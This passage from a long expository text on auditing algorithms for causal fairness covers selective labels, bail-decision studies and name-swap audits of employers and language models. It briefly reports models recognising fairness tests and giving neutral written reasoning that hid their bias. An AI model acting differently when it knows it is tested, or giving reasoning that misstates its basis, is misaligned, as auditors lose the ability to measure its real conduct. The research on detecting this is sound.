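| Those the bank lent to before | 50 of 90 (56%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The model treats the groups alike, but in the bank's records it seems to favour group 1, because the bank had turned away most of that group's weak applicants. If an analyst "corrects" the model by making it refuse a third of group 1's strong applicants at random, the approval rates in the records become equal, at 56 percent. But among everyone who would repay, the model now approves 50 percent of group 0 and 33 percent of group 1, so the correction has harmed the group that the bank was already treating more harshly.

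Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the gap that remains after such a correction *residual unfairness*. They trace it to unequal "benefit of the doubt", meaning here that the bank took a chance on applicants with weak records more often in group 0. They prove that a model corrected to satisfy equal opportunity in the records will disadvantage group 1 if the records understate, more for group 1 than for group 0 across the relevant cut-offs, how many good applicants the model rejects. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, group 1 was disadvantaged by every model they equalised to approve between 58 and 95 percent of the creditworthy people in the records.

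They also used records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among those stopped, it would target 11 percent of the innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and police precinct. Among innocent people in the reweighted data, the model would still target 11 percent of white people, but 14 percent of black people and 20 percent of white Hispanic people. These figures depend on the assumption that, within a precinct and race, the people police stop resemble everyone else in their other recorded features. That is doubtful, since those features include the reasons for suspicion.

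Reweighting is easier to justify if the bank has kept the files of rejected applicants, but it would still fail if the bank had used interviews to choose among applicants with weak records.

### When the decision-maker knew more than the data show

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on a prejudiced official's records can reverse the prejudice, rather than copy it as people often assume, when the official acts on information missing from the records. Suppose everyone in two groups has the same recorded features, and half of each group behave in a way that police find suspicious but do not write down. Of those who behave suspiciously, 40 percent carry contraband, compared with 10 percent of the rest, so the true rate is 25 percent in both groups. Police search only the suspicious people in group 0 but, out of prejudice, search everybody in group 1.

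| What the model predicts | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people searched | 40% | 25% |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as having none | 20% | 25% |
| Whether police will search | 50% | 100% |

A model trained only on searches rates group 1 as safer, although the groups are equally risky. The other two rows show the more familiar pattern, in which the model reproduces the prejudice against group 1. Rambachan and Roth call the first result *bias reversal*. They prove that, under their assumptions, the predicted risk for group 1 never rises, and may fall, as the police become more prejudiced against it. The proof assumes that police judge risk accurately but apply a lower threshold to group 1, and that they honestly record what they find, so it would not hold if officers planted evidence.

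These results are compatible with those of Kallus and Zhou, who mostly assume that nothing relevant is hidden. In their setting, the predictions are right but the fairness correction goes wrong, whereas in Rambachan and Roth's setting the predictions are wrong. So an auditor who knows only that past decisions were prejudiced can't tell which group the model will favour.

### The worst case at the school

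The tutor at the school had room for 30 of the 40 flagged boys, and the other 10 all failed. Exchangeability implied that the 30 would also have failed without tutoring. But if teachers picked the boys with the most supportive parents for tutoring, some of the 30 might have passed without it.

If we assume nothing about the 30 tutored boys, any number of them, k, might have passed without a tutor. They would join the 60 unflagged boys who passed, so the what-if false positive rate is

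k / (60 + k), where k is between 0 and 30.

The rate can be anything from 0 to 1/3 (30/90). The observed rate of 33 percent is at the top of this range because it counts every tutored boy as one who would have passed anyway. The girls' rate is zero because none had a tutor, so the gap between the sexes is also between 0 and 33 points. Data on more pupils from the same school would not narrow this range.

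An auditor can narrow it by limiting how different the tutored boys could be. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, place limits on

P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1, X) − P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 0, X),

the difference in untreated risk between treated and untreated people with the same features. For the flagged boys, the second term is 1. If the limit is 20 points, at least 80 percent of the tutored boys would have failed, so at most 6 would have passed.

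| Largest difference allowed | Tutored boys who might have passed | What-if false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (exchangeability) | 0 | 0% |
| 10 points | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5% |
| 20 points | 0 to 6 | 0 to 9% |
| 50 points | 0 to 15 | 0 to 20% |
| 100 points (no assumption) | 0 to 30 | 0 to 33% |

The form of the limit affects the result. Many older methods limit the ratio by which a hidden factor can change the odds of treatment. If we took the school's percentages as exact, any finite ratio would give a false positive rate of zero. Any boys who would have passed without the tutor would have had some chance of not getting one, so some of them would have appeared among the untutored boys, all of whom failed. But 10 untutored boys are far too few to support that conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues have a more general reason for limiting differences in outcomes instead, which is that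 an analyst may find it hard to say how hidden factors influenced decisions that judges or doctors made long ago.

The limit can come from a related outcome that the decision does not hide, such as whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another lender's loan, or from variation between officials who see similar cases. An auditor with neither can instead calculate the *breakdown level*, the amount of hidden confounding at which a conclusion stops holding. For instance, the conclusion that the school's gap is below 10 points holds unless the tutored boys' failure rate without a tutor would be about 22 points or more below that of the untutored boys. Someone who knows how the teachers chose which students got a tutor can judge whether that is plausible.

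Rambachan and colleagues applied this to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden confounding, a standard credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how much hidden confounding it would take to remove this difference. The data are selective because the bank chooses who gets an offer and the applicant then chooses whether to accept it. An analyst may understand the bank's choice well but know little about the applicant's.

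### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts sometimes assign cases to judges in rotation, and some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used these differences to evaluate rules for pretrial release. Suppose two judges have similar caseloads, and one releases 90 of 100 defendants while the other releases 70. We can let a model choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the 70 the strict judge released. The records contain the outcomes for both groups.

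In this comparison, the lenient judge's 10 detained defendants stay detained, so it can't show what they would have done if released. Rambachan and colleagues describe the resulting failure rate as one point in the range the data allow. Kallus and Zhou add that Lakkaraju and colleagues did not examine whether the rules were fair.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied that question using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, handled by 268 judges. They compared release rates for white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning whether they would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. This measure applies counterfactual equalized odds to the judge's decision and averages the racial gaps for defendants who would and would not commit misconduct into one number.

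Only one quantity for each race is missing. Let m₀ be the share of a group who would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Then

```
Release rate, no misconduct potential = P(released, no misconduct) / (1 − m₀)
Release rate, misconduct potential    = P(released, misconduct) / m₀
```

The numerators are in the records. The table uses Arnold and colleagues' overall rates and their preferred estimates of m₀.

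| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Estimated m₀ | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate, no misconduct potential | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate, misconduct potential | 59% | 53% |

Weighting the last two gaps by the share of all defendants in each category, roughly 61 and 39 percent, gives a disparity of 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues also adjust for the court and time of the hearing, since judges are comparable only within the same court and period. The adjustment lowers the raw gap in release rates from 7.2 to 6.8 points and the disparity at equal misconduct potential to 4.2 points. By this estimate, 62 percent of the gap comes from different treatment of equally risky defendants and the rest from differences in risk.

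### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

To estimate m₀, Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone, so that the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be m₀. No such judge exists, so they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and extend the curve to a release rate of 100 percent. If the misconduct rate were 30 percent for judges who release 80 percent of defendants and 32 percent for judges who release 90 percent, extending a straight line would give an m₀ of 34 percent.

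| Curve | m₀, white | m₀, Black | Disparity at equal misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The local linear method gives most weight to the judges closest to full release. Arnold and colleagues prefer it because it is the most flexible and gives the smallest disparity.

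The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Within a court and period, chance determines which judge a defendant gets. Statistical tests found no significant link between defendants' recorded features and their judges' leniency, though the result for Black defendants was fairly close to the usual threshold.
- Judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. This would fail if, for example, the amount of bail changed whether released defendants came to court.
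- A judge who is lenient in one court and period is similarly lenient in others. Relaxing this by estimating each borough separately gave similar but less precise results.
- The curve keeps its shape beyond the last judges in the data.

The most obvious objection is to the last assumption, because the defendants whom even lenient judges detain may be much more dangerous than the trend suggests. Arnold and colleagues tested the method on a quantity they could calculate for everyone, the misconduct rate predicted from defendants' recorded features. Their preferred curve, fitted to released defendants, recovered the average for Black defendants within its margin of error and narrowly missed the average for white defendants. This is reassuring about recorded risk, but the concern is about information that only the judge saw, which the test does not include.

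We can also use worst-case bounds instead of extrapolating. If a judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 30 of those released commit misconduct, then between 30 and 40 of the 100 would do so if all were free. With such bounds, the racial disparity is between 2 and 9 points at a release rate of 80 percent, and between 4 and 7 at 90 percent. Rambachan and colleagues also use variation between decision-makers to derive bounds rather than extrapolate. So the conclusion that judges treated equally risky defendants differently does not depend on extrapolation, although a precise estimate of the disparity does.

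However, the bounds depend on judges who actually release that many people. Some judges in the New York data may have release rates above 90 percent only because their rates were adjusted upward to account for riskier defendants in their courts or periods. Without the lenient judges, the data would not show whether there was a disparity. If white defendants' m₀ is 34.6 percent, the disparity disappears when Black defendants' m₀ reaches 51.6 percent, which is much higher than any of the estimates but still below 53.6 percent, the most that the overall records allow.

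The measure also takes misconduct potential as given, including any part of it that reflects unequal policing. Arnold and colleagues say that they measure only what the bail decision adds.

### An algorithm in the same courts

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method to a model they had trained on released defendants. The model used details of the charge and criminal history but not race. They set its cut-off so that it recommended releasing 73 percent of defendants, the share judges released.

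For a model, the analyst must also estimate the share of defendants of each race whom the model would release and who would commit misconduct. Judges detained some of these people, so the researchers extrapolated this share across judges too. They estimated it at 22.6 percent for white defendants and 21.3 percent for Black defendants.

The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points, nearly twice the judges' gap of 4.2 points. A simpler model had a gap of 6.7 points. The disparity arose even though race was not an input, because other inputs differed between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

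Most of the 7.9-point gap came from people who would commit misconduct. Dividing the extrapolated shares by m₀ gives the model's release rates for this group, which are 65 percent for white defendants and 49 percent for Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap was small and not statistically significant. An auditor who cares mainly about needless detention would therefore find much less to object to than one who looks only at the overall gap.

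The researchers also calculated the disparity using only released defendants, which lowered it by just 1.2 points. Selective labels made little difference here, perhaps because New York releases most defendants. No one could have known this in advance, and it may not be true of a bank that rejects most applicants. In a later paper, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) remove differences between equally risky white and Black defendants from a model's inputs. They report that this eliminates the measured disparity and, by correcting for the missing outcomes, improves accuracy.

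### Testing decisions without a rota

These designs are rarely available. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) note that related work on judges requires both plausibly random assignment and records of who made each decision. They offer a test for other settings that uses outcomes only for approved people.

An older method, the *outcome test*, compares success rates, but it can mislead. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally safe Black applicants. But in one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and 71 percent of borrowers in one group repay compared with 64 percent in the other, because the first group has more very safe applicants. The first group also gets more loans, which would be unlikely if the bank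 held it to a stricter standard.

Gaebler and Goel therefore look for a group with a lower approval rate and a higher success rate. They prove that decision-makers must be holding such a group to a higher threshold if the group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of success increases. This condition held approximately in their data on lending, law schools, bail and policing, although they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, it indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The test shows which group faces the higher threshold but not how much higher it is, and it can fail if officials find it much easier to judge risk in one group than in the other.

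### Frontiers with missing outcomes

Auditors may also want to know whether a better model was possible. A model is on the *fairness–accuracy frontier* if no other model could be more accurate for one group, or fairer between groups, without doing worse on another of these measures. With selective labels, we don't know how accurate the current model is or where the frontier lies.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, test whether a current model is on the accuracy-fairness frontier without assuming why outcomes are missing. They measure inaccuracy by the share of wrong predictions and fairness by demographic parity. Demographic parity does not involve outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain. They fill in each missing outcome with the current model's prediction, which is the assumption most favourable to that model.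 If another model still beats it, the current model is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were.

The school's model passes this test. If we assume that the 30 tutored boys would have failed without a tutor, the model makes no errors, so no other model can do better. Suppose instead that it had also flagged 10 boys and 10 girls who had no tutor and passed, and that their marks distinguished them from the pupils who failed. A model that didn't flag those 20 pupils would be more accurate for both sexes and equally fair, whatever the tutored boys would have done without a tutor.

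Liu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When a model fails the test, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes. The theorem requires the records to include some outcomes of each type for every kind of person, and the school example does not meet this requirement. Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical methods to apply the test to a finite sample.

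A model that passes is not necessarily good, because the test resolves every uncertainty in the model's favor. To locate the frontier exactly, Liu and colleagues assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, which is a form of exchangeability. They note that this assumption would hold if officials had made their decisions partly by lottery.

### What a lottery would add, and who would pay for it

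Suppose a bank that would normally reject 1,000 applicants approves 50 of them at random. If 20 of the 50 default, we can estimate that 400 of the 1,000 would have defaulted if approved. Because the bank chooses at random, exchangeability and positivity hold by design. The estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Halving that would take 200 loans, and comparing groups with that precision would take 200 in each.

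The bank would lose money on the defaults, and some borrowers would end up with debts and damaged credit records. A court that randomly released some people it would otherwise detain would put possible victims at risk without their consent. It would have no reason to detain anyone at random, because only release reveals Y(0). A child welfare hotline would have to choose at random not to investigate some calls, and it is hard to imagine how it could defend doing so with the most alarming ones.

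Drawing lots does the least harm when help is scarce. The school has 40 flagged boys and only 30 places, so 10 will miss out however it chooses. A draw would fill just as many places, but it would stop teachers from giving them to the boys they think would benefit most. If all 10 boys who lost the draw then failed, that would be much better evidence of how the other 30 would have done without help than the same result if teachers had chosen who got the places.

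Courts and banks could limit a lottery to borderline cases, where officials already disagree. New York's rota has a similar effect, since a borderline defendant may go home or to jail depending on which judge is on duty. But a lottery among borderline cases would provide little information about the people whom every judge would detain. To include them in an error rate, the analyst would again have to extrapolate or report bounds.

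## Experiments that change the input to a model

A lottery among real applicants affects who gets a job. An auditor who can query a model can avoid this by submitting the same fictitious application under two names and comparing the outputs. If each request starts a new session, the first application cannot influence the second.

Here, unlike with real decisions about people, we see both of the outcomes we want to compare. Write Ŷ(n, x) for the model's output when the name is n and the rest of the application is x. The effect of the name on this application is

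Ŷ(n, x) − Ŷ(n′, x),

and an audit averages this over many applications. Exchangeability and positivity hold by design, because the auditor decides which name goes on which file. If the model's answers vary at random, the auditor has to repeat each request.

Such an experiment can distinguish the two lenders that Hardt and colleagues described, whose records are identical. If we switch the language on a file from 1 to −1 and change nothing else, the score R* falls by 2 at the lender that uses language and stays the same at the lender that uses only income. Kilbertus and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what we can learn from records alone.

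The experiment measures how a signal of group membership affects the model's output, so the treatment is perceived race or sex. It does not measure how race or sex had already affected the application. For example, putting a boy's name on the record of the girl with 45 marks would not restore the 15 marks she had lost through lack of support.

### Fictitious job applicants

The design comes from research on employers. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. Some earlier studies sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but two actors differ in more than race and usually know what the study is about.

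In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan reported an experiment with paper résumés. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but not perceived that way by many people.

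Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names had to send about 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of the "racial soundingness of names".

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost responses. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

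### Fourteen language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

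The table shows six of the models. A positive gap favours white names.

| Model | Release | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
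| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

To decide whether a gap could be chance, Gao and colleagues used *McNemar's test*, which looks only at pairs whose two candidates got different answers. If the model favoured neither race, these pairs should split about evenly. GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,396 of them, so we would expect about 698 each way, but 953 favoured the white name. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

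(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Values above 3.84 occur by chance only 5 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the statistic is about 0.6.

Testing 14 models raises the risk of a false alarm. After a standard correction for this, one model favoured white names, seven favoured Black names, and six showed no clear gap. Models also differed on sex. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

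Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suspect that newer training methods caused it, but they did not test this. The evidence that later models rarely favour white names is strong, but the claim about the earlier generation depends on a single model, whose output was yes for 91 percent of candidates.

The last column of the table, calculated from the reported counts, shows how often changing the name changed a model's answer. GPT-oss-120b shows no clear preference for either race on average, yet its answer changed in almost 12 percent of pairs. Some of these changes may be random, and others may be responses to particular names rather than to race. But a model can have an average gap near zero and still be far from counterfactually fair to individual applicants.

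Details of the task can also widen the gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the models treated groups almost equally. When they added a real company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and any gaps favoured Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral justifications, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

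### Showing that a difference is small

An audit that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran address this problem unusually carefully in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026). They wanted to test a result from research on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

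They sent 40,726 requests to five models, mostly about hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they submitted 12 profiles under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. The 36 planned comparisons covered each combination of field, format and group (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

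To check that their analysis could detect a disparity, they altered the triage rankings to put one group at a known disadvantage, then estimated that disadvantage as if they didn't know it.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detects the two larger disparities. It gets the smaller ones roughly right, but an auditor could not tell them from zero.

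Vohra and Ravikiran also used *equivalence tests*, in which researchers choose a margin beforehand and conclude that the true difference lies within it only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval does. They took their margins from the disparities in the charitable aid study. The end of the confidence interval farther from zero is the *equivalence bound*. The table compares Black and white applicants in hiring.

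| Format | Estimated difference | Margin | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, first sample, in positions | 0.03 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Ranking, with 3,000 more requests | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The first ranking sample was too small to exclude a disparity of the published size. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they collected more data after seeing this estimate, and the larger sample excluded a disparity of that size. The data on rankings in lending and triage remained too imprecise to do so. The rating estimate narrowly passes its test, but it is also consistent with a small real advantage for Black names, since its 95 percent interval runs from 0.002 to 0.092 before correction.

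An applicant's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as any demographic signal. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic difference. The difference between the two effects is within the margin of error.

One of their follow-up experiments shows that choosing the names protects an auditor from confounding only if the names are balanced across the applications. With reworded instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score about a third of a standard deviation lower than those with white names. But the schedule that assigned names had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

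### Why the two hiring audits differ

In both studies, models made yes-or-no decisions about job applicants. Both included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' data. In Vohra and Ravikiran's data, the gap for all five models together was 0.2 points against Black names, with an interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favour. This interval excludes most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found, so a lack of precision can't fully explain the difference between the studies' results.

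The number of borderline cases probably matters, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the application is close to the model's cut-off. If a model firmly accepts seven of 12 profiles and firmly rejects the other five, no name will change its decisions. Gao and colleagues used thousands of postings with varied candidates, and between 2 and 15 percent of their pairs got different answers. Ratings can shift without crossing a cut-off. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings leaned slightly towards Black names, as most of the newer models did in the other study.

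The studies also used mostly different models, names and prompts. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models and found that the wording of the job posting can matter too. The prompts stated each candidate's race or sex and asked how strongly to recommend a job. Postings that stressed cultural fit and a polished style led to lower scores for non-white candidates, and postings with words such as "competitive" and "dominant" led to lower scores for women. Running the same models on the same profiles would be the best way to find out which of these differences matters most.

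### Emergency triage and pain relief

Two medical audits from 2026 seem to disagree even more. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) wrote 9,346 case descriptions based on real emergency visits to a Boston hospital, added invented names, and made a copy of each with the patient's sex and name changed. Five models rated the urgency of every case on a five-level scale. Changing the sex and name altered the rating in 9.9 percent of pairs for the least affected model and 43.8 percent for the most affected.

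A model whose ratings change often does not necessarily favour one sex. Nemotron-3-Super's ratings changed most often, but it underrated the female version slightly less often than the male version. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the female version 2.15 times as often as the male version. An observational check of DeepSeek's ratings against actual hospital admissions did not detect this difference, because the ratings were almost equally well calibrated for men and women.

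The experiment also shows which signal a model responds to. When Young and Matthews changed only the stated sex and kept the name, DeepSeek still underrated women 1.57 times as often as men. Gemini-3-Flash showed an imbalance only when they changed the name and sex together. Removing name, age and sex from the files cut Gemini's rate of changed ratings from 11.7 to 0.5 percent. That is close to its *noise floor* of 0.4 percent, the rate at which its answer changed when they sent the same request twice.

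The same researchers studied pain relief in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026). They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, mainly on 50 cases written by a clinician, and varied the patient's race and sex using either explicit labels or names. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise.

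Six differences passed a weaker correction within individual models. All six favoured Black patients, and all came from cases that stated the patient's race.

The two audits are compatible because the triage figures count every rating that changed, while the pain study mainly compares averages, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the pain study, however, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the same request did. The audits also used different models, and one used real hospital records while the other used short written cases.

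In an early version of the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. Copied ratings could not reveal bias in how the models judged pain, so Young and Matthews removed the ratings.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between patients. Depending on the configuration, a white man received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of answers. Two copies of the same model, running at different numerical precision and on different software, differed by about 25 percentage points. An audit of one copy therefore may not apply to the other.

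### What else a name carries

A name may suggest a person's age, region or social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class by looking up the education of mothers of children with each first name, and found that it had little relationship with callbacks. This makes class a less likely explanation for their result, though mothers' education is only one sign of class.

The choice of individual names can also distort the results. In the first part of the pain study, the model gemma3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. This part used two white male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, the other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, Young and Matthews might have reported a racial difference that was mostly a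 response to one name.

A model may associate a name with social class without using that association in its decisions, so asking it what a name suggests is a poor substitute for testing those decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When the models guessed a person's schooling from the surname alone, seven gave elite surnames significantly higher odds of a prestigious education than common ones. When the models assessed applications that differed only in surname, an elite surname had an effect close to zero in most of them.

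A model may also fail to connect a name with race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, explicit labels, earlier conversations and dialect as demographic cues. They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black 99 percent of the time when given an explicit label, but only 9 to 36 percent when given a distinctively Black name, depending on the list of names.

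The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another indicated a disadvantage, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. In 32 percent of cases, an auditor using a single cue would have found a different direction from the one most cues indicated.

Dialect differed most from the other cues. One model, OLMo2-7B, never identified users as Black from requests in African American Vernacular English, but its advice still changed with the dialect. Translating a request into another dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary as well as what it suggests about the user, so the comparison does not hold everything else fixed. But people who speak a dialect do write that way, and if they get worse advice because of it, they are harmed whatever the model infers about their race.

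Removing names does not remove every signal either. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on résumés with membership of an alumni network, at either a historically Black institution such as Morehouse College or a mostly white one such as Emory University, and gaps between the groups appeared again. Colleges also differ in prestige, so the researchers tested whether race was responsible by changing the model's activations. They had used separate examples to find a direction in the activations that distinguishes Black from white people, and they moved the activations for each résumé to the midpoint along that direction. This sharply reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

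### When models recognise the test

A model may behave unusually well if it realises that an application is fake, as an employer may. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had sent them earlier and asked what each one was for. When a request contained the same application under four names of different races, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list. Without a list, they described it as such a test 89 percent of the time.

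When asked to rank these identical applications, the models always declared a tie. They also always did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which suggests they weren't just behaving well because the test was obvious. Since the instructions allowed ties, the result is weak evidence about how the models treat race.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised sets, in which the four applications differed in quality. Each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each list position, so the researchers could measure the effect of race across many sets even though no single set looked like a test. When models were given the list of purposes, they called 70 percent of the disguised sets fairness tests, but they also called 74 percent of sets with no racial contrast fairness tests. When they were asked to describe the purpose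 in their own words, they called only 2 percent of the disguised sets fairness tests. This difference suggests that the list prompted the answer and that the disguise mostly worked.

### Equal treatment of names and unequal selection

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply to a firm, and its model recommends an interview for everyone who has done an internship and nobody else. Sixty of the white applicants have done one, but only 30 of the Black applicants have, because the companies offering internships rejected half of the Black candidates they would have accepted if those candidates had been white.

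An auditor swaps the names on all 200 applications and no recommendation changes, even though the firm interviews white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants. Trying more names, disguising the test or changing the dialect would not change any recommendations either, because the model uses only the internship.

| What changes | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 100 |
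| The names on their applications | 30 of 100 |
| How the internship companies treated them | 60 of 100 |

Even if the model favoured Black names by 3 points, as Llama-3.1-8B did, a gap of 27 points would remain. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) found a similar limit with US census data. Barach rescored people as if their sex, race and age were those of the advantaged groups, then corrected the decisions that changed. Selection rates moved closer together but did not become equal, because features such as education and working hours were correlated with the protected attributes.

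Whether the firm should drop its internship rule depends on how well people without internships would do the job, which is their Y(1). Suppose 80 percent of applicants with internships and 80 percent of those without would do it well. The model then selects 48 of the 80 capable white applicants and 24 of the 80 capable Black applicants, and changing the applicants' names would not change whom it selects.

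## Turning a causal measure into a rule for decisions

The firm interviews only people with internships, so it selects twice as many capable white applicants as capable Black ones. An auditor can use this gap as a *diagnosis*, a reason to find out where it comes from and whether the internship rule is worth keeping. A regulator could instead impose a *constraint* by requiring the gap to be zero. The firm could comply by also interviewing 30 Black applicants without internships, 24 of whom would do the job well. But it could equally comply by rejecting a random half of the white applicants with internships, which would help nobody.

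*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 Idaho bill that would have imposed such a constraint by requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. The bill never passed. Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal constraints usually lead to policies that everyone involved would want to replace.

### A college with limited places

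Their example is a college with places for half its applicants. It sees each applicant's race and test score, X, and A = 1 marks a group that has had fewer educational opportunities. The admissions committee values both graduation and diversity, so the utility of admitting someone is

u(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ × A,

where Y(1) = 1 means that the applicant would graduate if admitted. Committee members may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity. A member with λ = 0 cares only about graduation. One with λ = 0.25 prefers a disadvantaged applicant to any other applicant whose chance of graduating is less than 25 percentage points higher.

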